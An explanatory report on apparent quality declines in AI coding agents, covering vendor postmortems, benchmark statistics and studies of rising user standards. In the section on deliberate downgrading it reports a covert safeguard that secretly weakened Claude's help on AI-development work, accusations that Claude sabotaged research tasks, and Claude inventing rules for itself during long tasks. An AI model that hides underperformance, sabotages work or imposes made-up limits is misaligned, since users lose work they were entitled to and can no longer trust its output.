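The recent model GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA. Yet Artificial Analysis put it at 57 on the Intelligence Index, level with the larger GPT-6 Astra, at about 15 percent of Astra's cost per task. The firm tested the coding agents in OpenAI's own Codex harness at maximum effort, so an unfamiliar harness or a low effort setting is unlikely to explain the lower SWE-Atlas score.

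The firm's test is a version of a benchmark from Scale AI's research group. According to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, the agent has to understand a complex codebase by running it and connecting information from many files. A developer relies on this skill when she asks the agent where an application calculates tax and what else would change if she moved that step. Writing tests and restructuring code (refactoring) have separate leaderboards.

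If the score is a pass rate, the formula at the start of this section gives the minimum share of negative flips. A net loss of 14 points means that at least 14 percent of the tasks flipped from pass to fail, and more did if the new model also passed tasks that the old one failed.

The loss looks much smaller in the firm's Coding Agent Index, where Sol fell by only 3 points. In September that index combined three tests, apparently as a simple average. GPT-6 Astra scored 56 percent on Terminal-Bench, 62 on SWE-Atlas-QnA and 68 on DeepSWE, and its index score was 62 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the index still worked this way in November, Sol's other two results must have risen by about 5 points in total, which hid part of the fall. GPT-6 Astra also had mixed results, beating the older GPT-5.6 Sol by 7 points on the index but scoring 4 points lower on DeepSWE.

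OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Sol as smarter and more efficient than its predecessor and said it came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. This result is compatible with the fall, since writing code and explaining it are different tasks. The efficiency may have contributed to the fall, because OpenAI advertises that the new models use fewer output tokens, and a model that writes less may leave out key facts, as Sol did. This is a guess, but a user can test it by asking for a complete answer and checking whether it includes the missing facts.

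A developer who depends on such answers can pin her software to a snapshot, which prevents a new model from replacing the old one without her knowledge and gives her time to adjust her prompts. Pinning doesn't make the old version more reliable, so a report that fails in one run out of ten will keep failing at that rate. The protection also lasts only as long as the vendor offers the snapshot.

She can also build a private regression test from her own work. For code, for example, she might collect 30 questions that the old version answers well, list the facts each answer must contain, and run every question several times on both versions before switching. If an update breaks 10 percent of such questions, independently of each other, a set of ten has a 65 percent chance of including at least one that breaks, and a set of 30 has a 96 percent chance. Because her questions and answers are not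 public, a vendor is also much less likely to have trained on them. The test will not detect regressions in kinds of work that she left out. If only the answers about code get worse, she can keep using the old snapshot for code.

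## Changes in the product and servers around the model

Pinning a snapshot keeps a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) the same, but the software and servers around the model can still change and make its answers worse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both traced user complaints to such changes.

### The path of a request

Suppose the billing developer asks her coding agent why an invoice shows the wrong tax rate. Her question is a small part of what reaches the model. The harness adds the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning. It also attaches an effort setting. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that choosing a model selects a fixed set of weights, while effort controls how many files Claude reads, how many tools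 it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user.

The request then goes to the vendor's servers. Classifiers, programs that look for dangerous topics, may block it or pass it to a weaker model. In some products a router chooses between a quick model and a slower one. A load balancer then picks a group of servers to do the work. Those servers calculate a probability for every possible next token, select a token, and repeat until the answer is complete. The harness then reads the answer, edits the files, runs any commands in the answer and sends back the results.

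Vendors order these stages differently, and some products lack some of them. Quality has dropped at each stage in the past two years, in some cases because a vendor lowered it.

| Stage | What happened | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Claude Code told the model to write less | April 2026 |
| Conversation history | Claude Code deleted earlier reasoning | March–April 2026 |
| Effort setting | Claude Code lowered its default | March–April 2026 |
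| Classifiers | Fable 5 weakened some answers without notice | June 2026 |
| Router | ChatGPT's switch between GPT-5 models broke | August 2025 |
| Load balancer | Anthropic sent requests to the wrong servers | August–September 2025 |
| Token selection | Claude's servers picked unsuitable words | August–September 2025 |
| Commands on the user's computer | Codex ran them with the wrong settings | October 2025–January 2026 |

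The software around a model can affect performance as much as a new model does. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where they do.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had got worse. A senior director at the chip company AMD wrote that Claude had "regressed to the point it cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" (Axios, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three separate changes. Each change affected different users at different times, so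 the symptoms varied widely (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026).

The first change was to the default effort level. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with the default set to "high". Some users found that the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and that it used a lot of tokens. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to "medium". In its internal tests, this led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, which the company considered a good trade. It published no figures, but the loss on hard tasks may have been larger than the average loss.

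Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic had explained the change in a message inside the product, and it then added a startup notice and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the change, and it later set the default for the new Opus 4.7 even higher, at "xhigh".

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later refer back to why it made an edit. The servers also cache a processed copy of the conversation so they don't have to process the whole text again at every step. They discard this copy after a period of inactivity, so a user who returns after a long break has to wait and pay for the whole conversation to be processed again. Anthropic decided that if a session had been idle for over an hour,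 Claude Code would delete the old reasoning once and then continue as before.

Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. Suppose the billing developer's agent works out before lunch that it must round the tax only once. After lunch it can still see its edits but not the reason for them, so it may add a second rounding step. If a user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning from the current turn. Users reported that the agent forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also made the cached copies useless, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

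The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and there is no reason for an ordinary test to pause that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One, a change in how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. When it later used its own models to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

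The third change arrived with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model wrote more than its predecessor, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. So Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had found no regression in weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limit on 20 April.

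A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model solves 80 percent of tasks, a tester comparing two separate samples needs about 1,400 tasks in each for a 3-point difference to equal two standard errors. Testing both versions on the same tasks lowers that number, but many coding benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks. A broad set of tests will also show a drop somewhere by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models got worse on the same test, though Anthropic did not say how many tasks the test contained.

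From 11 to 15 April, the newest version of Claude Code had none of the three problems. Users who noticed a decline in those days may have been running an older version, since the fix for the deleted reasoning came in a software update. If they were already on the newest version, the postmortem does not explain their complaints.

None of the changes affected Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. A tester who ran a benchmark through the API in early April could have correctly reported that Opus 4.6 was as good as ever, while people using the same model in Claude Code got worse results.

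### The server faults of August and September 2025

The API was not safe the year before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the servers themselves.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic mistakenly started sending some ordinary, shorter Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. It was preparing those servers for a version of the model with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, and they gave worse answers. At first the error affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to the load balancer on 29 August made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

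Misdirected requests were far less common for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misdirected peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. Two firms using the same model in the same week could therefore disagree about whether anything was wrong.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that run on Google's TPU chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

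The third fault was the hardest to find. To choose each token Claude writes, the servers rank the possible tokens, discard the very unlikely ones and draw at random from the rest. The model is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over many chips, and sorting them takes time. Anthropic used a faster, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. But a bug in the compiler, which translates engineers' code into chip instructions, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token.

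Suppose the model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 95 percent, "a" and "located" 2 percent each, and "Lyon" 1 percent. If "Paris" drops out, the servers have to choose among the other three, whose probabilities rise to 40, 40 and 20 percent. The model's weights are the same and it still gives "Paris" the highest probability, but the chance that the answer is "Lyon" has risen from 1 percent to 20 percent.

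Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, when its servers sometimes dropped the most probable token because steps of the calculation rounded numbers differently. In late August 2025, its engineers fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed, but it had also been hiding the compiler bug. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

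The bug came and went depending, for example, on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could succeed and then fail a moment later. It also occurred only at certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so the quality of one person's answer may have depended on how many other requests were processed with it. Users who thought Claude got worse at certain hours could therefore have been right, even if Anthropic had not lowered quality to cope with demand.

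Before a change goes live, Anthropic runs benchmarks, checks some answers by hand and tries the change on a small group of users, but none of this caught the faults. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that it had relied too much on noisy tests, and that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a test can still pass. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults occurred. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's load balancer change, which seemed routine.

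### Why averages hide a rare fault

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misdirected answers were. Suppose a request normally succeeds 80 percent of the time, and 40 percent of the time on the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of requests go there, the average falls by

0.008 × (80 − 40) = 0.32 points,

from 80 to about 79.7 percent. To detect this at two standard errors by comparing separate samples from before and after, a tester would need about 125,000 tasks in each. At the worst hour's rate of 16 percent the average falls by 6.4 points, and about 300 tasks would be enough, provided that the tester ran them on the affected servers in that hour.

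A user is much more likely to meet the fault than the average suggests. If each request has an independent 0.8 percent chance of going to the wrong server, the chance that at least one of 50 does is

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ = 33 percent.

However, a user could encounter the fault without noticing it. These 50 requests would include about 10 failures anyway, and the fault would add only 0.16 of a failure on average. If every request were independent, few people would have had reason to complain about the early phase.

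But the requests were not independent. Anthropic calls its routing "sticky" because follow-up requests are likely to go to the server that handled the earlier one. The table shows how this affects users who each send 50 requests, if the fault still affects 0.8 percent of all requests.

| How the load balancer assigns requests | Users who meet the fault | Misdirected requests per affected user | Extra failures per affected user |
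| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each request separately | 33% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| In sessions of 10 | 3.9% | 10 | 4 |
| All 50 together | 0.8% | 50 | 20 |

The overall average is the same in all three rows. In the last row, 992 users out of 1,000 notice nothing and the other eight see their failures rise from 10 to 30. Those eight are likely to complain, and colleagues who try the same prompts will find nothing wrong. Anthropic's routing was somewhere between the first row and the last, since follow-up requests usually stayed on the same server.

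The 30 percent figure for Claude Code users counts everyone who had at least one misdirected message, from people who lost an afternoon's work to people who got one slightly worse answer in three weeks.

### The router at GPT-5's launch

OpenAI had a shorter but more public failure that August, when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with an automatic router. According to VentureBeat, the router chose between four variants of the model, from "nano" to "pro", with an optional thinking mode for harder problems.

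The next day Sam Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been down "for a chunk of the day" and that "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025; also reported in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). He promised to adjust how the router chose a model, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on thinking manually.

Suppose a thinking model solves 80 percent of hard questions and a quick one solves 50 percent. If the router sends hard questions to the quick model instead, users' accuracy on those questions falls from 80 to 50 percent, even though the thinking model's launch score is still correct. OpenAI did not say how large the real loss was or how many people it affected. The fault also cannot explain complaints about GPT-5 from later weeks, or from people who missed the personality of the older GPT-4o, which Altman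 agreed to bring back for paying users.

A working router can also lower quality. The Decoder (2025) reported that, from the following week, ChatGPT would move users who reached their message limits to "mini" versions of GPT-5 until the limits reset. OpenAI announced this, but a user who missed the announcement could easily mistake the smaller model's answers for a decline in GPT-5.

### A fault that OpenAI's own search missed

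Users made similar complaints about OpenAI's Codex in autumn 2025, around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. OpenAI gave a group of engineers a week to look for causes and moved all its staff to the set-up that customers used. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several small problems and a gradual change in how people used the tool, but no single large problem.

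Some older machines gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI stopped using them. In fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions, a bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-sentence, for example from English to Korean. The model also sometimes deleted and rewrote a file when an edit failed, which could cause serious problems if something interrupted it halfway.

The change in use involved compaction, in which Codex has the model summarise a conversation that has nearly filled the context window and start again from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that results got worse with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used it. Customers were also connecting more outside tools, and simpler set-ups did better in OpenAI's tests. A developer who gave Codex increasingly long jobs could therefore see its work get worse without any update.

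The engineers also ruled out some possible causes. They reviewed more than 100 changes to the interface between Codex and the model, and found that one had added two blank-line characters to each request, which did not affect performance. They tested every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards and found no decline.

Yet one of those versions contained a fault. Fitch, an outside developer, writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a security measure OpenAI first shipped in version 0.43, on 1 October, changed the environment variables for the commands that Codex ran. These settings tell a program such things as where to find other software. On some computers, the change made Codex fall back on other ways of working without an obvious error message. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and his timeline dates the fix to the next day.

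This is Fitch's own account, and it doesn't show how many of the autumn's complaints the fault explains. Fitch says the fault appeared only in the released program and only with certain computer set-ups, so many users would never have encountered it. Those conditions would also explain why OpenAI's tests of successive versions found nothing. A vendor's report that it has found no large fault is therefore weak evidence against one user's complaint.

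### The dispute over deliberate downgrading

Many users suspect that vendors secretly weaken models to save computing power. In spring 2026, much of the speculation was that Anthropic had scaled Claude back to control costs or free capacity for Mythos, its more powerful model. Anthropic told Axios that it had lowered the default effort but denied that computing limits or Mythos were the reason. It had already said in its 2025 postmortem, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

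The known faults mostly support the denial. One put Thai words into English answers, which would not have saved money. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning made each request more expensive because the servers could no longer reuse their cached copies. After the compiler fault, Anthropic switched to an exact method of ranking tokens and accepted a small loss of efficiency. Its reports also include dates, version numbers and mechanisms, some of which customers could compare with their own records.

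The lower effort default is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's denial. Anthropic made medium effort the default even though its own tests had shown slightly worse results. It wrote in its postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is true of the weights. But from 4 March, customers who kept the default settings got less work out of the same model. Anthropic said one benefit was that users would get more out of their usage limits. Such limits presumably exist in part because computing power is scarce, so "not due to computing constraints" rules out less than it seems to.

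OpenAI made a more limited commitment in August 2025. The Decoder reports that Altman warned of a serious capacity shortage and said the company would be open about any tradeoffs. That promise would allow OpenAI to lower quality under load as long as it told users.

Outsiders can't fully verify any of these promises. Trackers that repeat the same tests every day may catch a large decline, but they can't show which server answered, what numerical precision it used, or whether a classifier intervened. The vendors hold those records and also wrote the postmortems. Complete records would show what changed and when, but people could still dispute the motive.

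Two months after saying that it never intentionally degraded its models, Anthropic secretly did so for requests to help develop advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. The first version of the system card for Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, described this as a safeguard. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. The safeguard would make Claude less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal values as it ran, or adding a small set of extra trained weights. Users were notified when Fable 5's other safeguards switched them to a weaker model, but they would not be notified when this one was applied.

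Anthropic's reason was safety rather than cost. It did not want Claude to speed up AI development at companies with weaker precautions. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. As with the averages above, a small overall percentage can include a large effect on a few users. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken the responses to roughly 30 percent of their requests. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would make that share lower.

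Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and called the hidden limits "appalling", and the policy expert Dean Ball, who called them "secret sabotage". After a refusal, a researcher would have known to look for help elsewhere, but because the limits were hidden, she could spend a week on a poor answer and blame the method or herself. Anthropic apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made the safeguard visible. According to the system card's changelog for 11 June, requests of this kind now go to an Opus model.

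Users can miss a switch between models even when the product discloses it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had scored.

Suspicion continued after the reversal. In November 2026 the entrepreneur Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models tried to sabotage AI research tasks at every step, according to РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work or that it weakened answers about AI research when serving requests. He made an exception for what he called a mistake in Fable 5's first two days, although the original system card had presented it as a policy. He said that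 some of the behaviour was excessive caution, in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and follows them too strictly.

Arbus also said that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's research abilities that could greatly speed up AI development. In his view, this limits what the model can do but is not sabotage. A user whose research task fails may not care about the difference, but it matters for the dispute because customers can plan around a limit that the company admits to.

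A model's own account of why it failed or whether it was weakened is worthless as evidence, either against a vendor or in its favour. Several accusers asked Claude why it had failed and published its confession. Drew Breunig, another founder, pointed out that a model will nearly always apologise after a bad session, even if its decision was right. In April an analyst asked Claude whether Anthropic had secretly weakened it, and Axios printed its reply that the claim overstated what had happened. A model cannot observe the servers it runs on, so Claude could only repeat what it had read or guess.

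### Promised remedies and a later incident

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised tests that would better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also promised better tools for tracing complaints without reading private conversations. These measures may have helped when complaints returned in March 2026, as the company says it could immediately confirm that the servers and the API were fine. But the new problems were in Claude Code, which server tests do not cover.

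In the 2026 postmortem, Anthropic therefore made promises about the product: more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, every change to the system prompt would have to pass a broad set of tests on each model, and any change that might reduce the model's intelligence would be released gradually after a waiting period. Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits. The broader tests should catch another prompt like the 25-word limit, since the company found that one with a broader test. They might not catch a bug that appears only after an hour's break, unless somebody thinks to test for it.

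Both companies also came to depend more on complaints. Anthropic said users had made its 2026 fixes possible by posting specific, reproducible examples. Tibo reported that a new feedback command let OpenAI trace a bad Codex session to the exact hardware that ran it. He said the engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day, and OpenAI made the team permanent.

OpenAI reported another incident on its public status page on 27 October 2026, under the title *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*. It listed three parts of the API as affected, including the one that handles large batches of requests. In its first notice, OpenAI said only that it was investigating a potential issue and checking how it affected users.

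## How to tell a real decline from rising standards

A wave of complaints shows that people are unhappy with a product, but not that the product has changed. The people who post are mostly those who had a bad week. If a million people use an agent, and one in a thousand has a bad week by chance and writes about it, there will be a thousand complaints even though the agent hasn't changed. Complaints also increase if users come to expect more while the answers stay as good as before.

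In the 2026 Hacker News forum post *Is it just me, or has Claude Opus gotten worse recently?*, the user de6u99er wrote that Claude Opus was editing unrelated files and guessing instead of checking the code. Most replies agreed, but they described different faults. One user found the model too wordy, others found it slow, and another said it searched for keywords when it should have read the whole file. One user thought every vendor's models had declined since the spring, an impression that rising standards would also produce. Another said Opus worked better than ever, and that he had caused an earlier decline himself with conflicting instruction files.

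Dismissing complaints is risky too. Anthropic says that it could not at first distinguish the March 2026 reports about Claude Code from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests did not reproduce the problems. It later confirmed three causes in the product. Willison (2026) concluded that the high volume of complaints "was grounded in real problems". But people can also misjudge their own results. The developers in METR's trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

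### Votes on models that did not change

To tell whether a product got worse or its users got stricter, researchers need people to judge the same unchanged product over a long period without knowing which product it is. Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, happened to collect such data. Visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. They learn the models' names only after voting.

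Chen and colleagues, who proposed the acceptance threshold described earlier, analysed the site's public voting record in a preprint. They kept only votes on pairs of models that should not change (dated snapshots and models with fixed public weights). That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, from May 2023 to August 2024.

The analysis compared each pair of models with itself over time, so the arrival of better models could not affect the result directly. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each half of the period, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

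In the researchers' model, a voter perceives the two answers as having quality q₁ and q₂ and accepts nothing below a threshold r. The voter rejects both answers when

max(q₁, q₂) < r.

Suppose two models' answers deserve a 6 and a 5 out of 10. A voter who accepts only answers above 5.5 picks the first. If that threshold later rises to 6.5, the voter rejects both, but would still prefer the first if forced to choose. A rising threshold therefore increases rejections without changing which model is better.

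The votes from 2024 fit this pattern. The stronger model won 66.5 percent of the votes that picked a winner, and that share showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in just over seven months. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level, but only 8 percent of the votes date from that year.

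A stable ranking makes it unlikely that voters had become careless or that only the stronger models had declined. But the ranking could stay the same if everybody had started to ask harder questions, because both answers might get worse together. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on many subsets of the votes.

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
| --- | --- |
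| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |
| Easy English prompts, one question each | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| Models with public weights | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Pairs judged over at least six months | 1.10 |

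The second row is the within-voter test, which covers 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. These voters' own verdicts became harsher over time, so the public did not become harsher only because sceptics replaced enthusiasts. Later newcomers also started with higher standards than earlier ones. Both groups may have got used to better AI elsewhere, since a first-time voter in 2024 had probably already used other chatbots.

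Harder prompts explain little of the rise. When the researchers accounted for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty labels, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. They had only these labels and not the prompts, so they could have missed a change in the prompts that the labels don't capture.

A vendor can also change how it serves a fixed snapshot, for example by using a new system prompt. Stable answer lengths are some evidence against this, though a change could make answers worse without making them shorter. The drift across models is better evidence, because rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models with enough votes, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. For each model, the researchers estimated the drift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that estimate, which left only 0.19 points. A fault at OpenAI could not have made voters reject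 pairs of other companies' models. A change that Chatbot Arena applied to every model could have, but rejections also kept rising between changes to the site's voting page.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Half of the votes concern pairs that the site tested for about two months or less, so the long-term rise comes from linking many short periods. The researchers identified voters by network address, and a whole office can share one address. They cannot tell whether people raised their threshold or noticed more flaws. They also cannot prove that better models caused the change, because the average quality of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time. The data end in August 2024 and cover short chats that people chose to have on a website for comparing AI. An agent that spends an hour on a billing system may raise expectations faster or more slowly.

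Standards on Chatbot Arena rose gradually and for nearly all models. A voter who rejected both answers in 17 out of 100 comparisons would reject about 19 out of 100 a month later. So if complaints about one product double in a week while its rivals' users notice nothing, a fault or a viral post is a more likely cause than rising standards. This rule isn't perfect, because rejections on the site also jumped by 5 points around the arrival of GPT-4o in May 2024.

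The study also helps explain why launch scores can rise for years while users remain dissatisfied. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against an average one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4 percent of comparisons in the first month and 20.6 percent in the last.

### When ratings rise for the wrong reason

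Users' ratings can also make a model look better than it is. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and that this may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

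In the threshold model, flattery raises the quality a user perceives. Someone who gets enthusiastic praise for a weak business plan may press thumbs-up right away and discover the plan's problems months later.

Users can even praise an improvement that never happened. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage, a developer of a consumer AI product described announcing changes before they had reached the live product. Users immediately said the "missing" performance had returned. This is one anonymous person's recollection, but it illustrates the risk of asking users whether a fix has worked.

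### What a user's logs can show

Claude Code saves a record of every session on the user's computer, and in April 2026 such records became the most detailed evidence against it. According to VentureBeat (2026), AMD's Stella Laurenzo posted an analysis of 6,852 session files, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her as saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. But the numbers seem to come from only one engineer, since benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, gives the same counts and says that Claude produced the analysis from his own data.

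One measure was how many files the agent read per edit. An agent that edits a file it has not read is more likely to break the code around the edit. The table shows this measure alongside changes that Anthropic has confirmed.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | What Anthropic changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 now decided for itself how long to think |
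| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Lower default effort |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug began deleting earlier reasoning |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

The agent clearly behaved differently in March than in early February. But most of the fall in the ratio came before Anthropic lowered the default effort in March. benvanik treats 30 January to 12 February as the good period, although the ratio was already falling steeply during it. His percentages also imply that the good period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 from 8 to 23 March.

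His work also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he began running five to ten or more, across ten projects. His requests to the model rose from about 1,500 in February to 119,000 in March, while the number of prompts he typed hardly changed. Agents that work on new projects or share work with other agents may read fewer files per edit even if the model is just as good.

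Some of the other measures are weaker. benvanik wrote a script that made the agent keep working when it tried to stop with phrases such as "known limitation" or "should I continue?". The script caught 173 cases after 8 March and none before, but he had added each phrase in response to a specific incident, so it was bound to find more of them in the later period. He also found that he used "great" in his prompts about half as often as before. This shows that he was frustrated, but rising standards could also have caused his frustration.

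The analysis also estimated the length of the model's reasoning from the coded signature attached to each block. Where both were visible, the signature's length closely tracked the length of the reasoning. By this estimate, the typical block shrank 67 percent, from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month. VentureBeat reports that a viral post then claimed Claude had become 67 percent "dumber". Shorter reasoning may be worse, but nobody had measured a 67 percent loss of quality.

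The analysis linked the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users, which took effect between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied as bcherny that this changed only the display, not how much the model thought. To explain the earlier fall in reasoning, he pointed to the adaptive thinking that came with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and to a lower default effort, which he dated to 3 March. Of these, only adaptive thinking came early enough to affect February, and he said it tends to work better than a fixed thinking allowance.

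Another user sent in five sessions that had gone wrong at high effort. bcherny read them and found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He said Anthropic was investigating and suggested switching off adaptive thinking. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the sessions tried it and still got poor results.

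Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April partly supported the complaint. It confirmed that lowering the default effort had been a mistake and that, starting on 26 March, a bug had deleted the agent's reasoning. benvanik's data end on 1 April, so they include the bug's first week. He interrupted the agent 5.9 times per 1,000 tool calls before that week and 11.4 times around it, which is consistent with the agent losing its earlier reasoning. The third confirmed cause, a limit on reply length, took effect after 1 April.

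The postmortem didn't list hidden reasoning or adaptive thinking as a cause, or explain the fall in February. Laurenzo was right that the product had got worse by March, but her evidence cannot show when the decline began or how much each change contributed, because the model, the settings and the work all changed within a few weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that users complained of feeling "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, which is understandable because the company first defended the lower default and later called it the wrong tradeoff.

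### Repeated benchmarks and daily trackers

A repeated benchmark has the same weakness as a log if the tasks change between runs. On 12 April 2026, BridgeMind posted that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent on its hallucination test, BridgeBench, and from second place to tenth. BridgeMind called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model, and the post spread widely.

VentureBeat reports that Paul Calcraft, an outside software and AI researcher, found that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks that both runs shared, the score fell only from 87.6 to 85.4 percent, and most of that drop came from one invented answer in a test that nobody had repeated. (The first run's two figures, 83.3 and 87.6, presumably reflect different scoring methods.) On a test with six tasks, a single failure can lower the score by almost 17 points. BridgeMind's numbers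 therefore provided almost no evidence of a decline, even though Claude Code did have faults that spring.

Public trackers avoid this problem by running the same tasks every day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that runs 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks in the ordinary version of Claude Code, with no special harness, so it can detect changes in the product as well as in the model. Because 50 tasks is a small sample, a daily result has to move by about 14 points to be statistically significant, a weekly one by about 5 and a four-week one by just over 2.

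How likely is such a tracker to notice a real decline? Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give a formula for tests that compare two versions on the same tasks:

chance of detection = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(N/f))

Here δ is the real decline, N is the number of tasks and f is the share of tasks whose result differs between the two versions. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and 1.645 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If 30 percent of results differ, which is plausible for an agent whose results vary from run to run, the formula gives these approximate chances:

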